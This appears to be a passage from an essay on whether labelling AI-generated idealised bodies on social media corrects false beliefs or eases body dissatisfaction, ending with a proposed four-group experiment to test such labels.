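False beliefs can matter for body image too. Axios found dozens of posts with AI-generated body transformations or fitness influencers, some of which promoted wellness products. A teenager who mistakes such a transformation for a real person's progress may believe that a diet produces those results and try it. A label contradicts that belief, so it might prevent a harmful diet even if it didn't reduce body dissatisfaction. Neither *Filtering Trust* nor Kaplan's thesis measured this effect.

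An AI label on a wholly synthetic woman is more informative than a retouching label, which leaves open how far the real woman differs from the picture. A clear AI label means that there is no real woman. If viewers compared themselves with a body mainly because it belonged to a real person, the AI label should work better. The result of *Filtering Trust* is discouraging on that point, and it fits MacCallum and Widdows's argument that people keep striving for an ideal they know nobody attains.

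Bennett's explanation leaves open the possibility that a compulsory label on every copy would help where telling a woman privately that the picture is AI-made would not. If she worries that other people take the picture for real, a compulsory label might reassure her because she would know that everyone else had seen it too. No experiment seems to have tested this, and an experiment on one person at a time would not produce this effect.

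Researchers could test AI labels by showing three groups of women the same idealised AI-generated bodies, with no label, with an AI label, or with an AI label and a statement that everyone who sees the picture also sees the label. A fourth group would see AI-generated women of average size, to show how much harm the idealised bodies do without a label. Besides measuring body dissatisfaction, the researchers should ask the women how common such bodies are, whether the diet or product in the post would produce one, and what other people expect women to look like. Answers to the first two questions would show whether the label corrects false beliefs, and answers to the third would show whether it eases the worry that Bennett describes.
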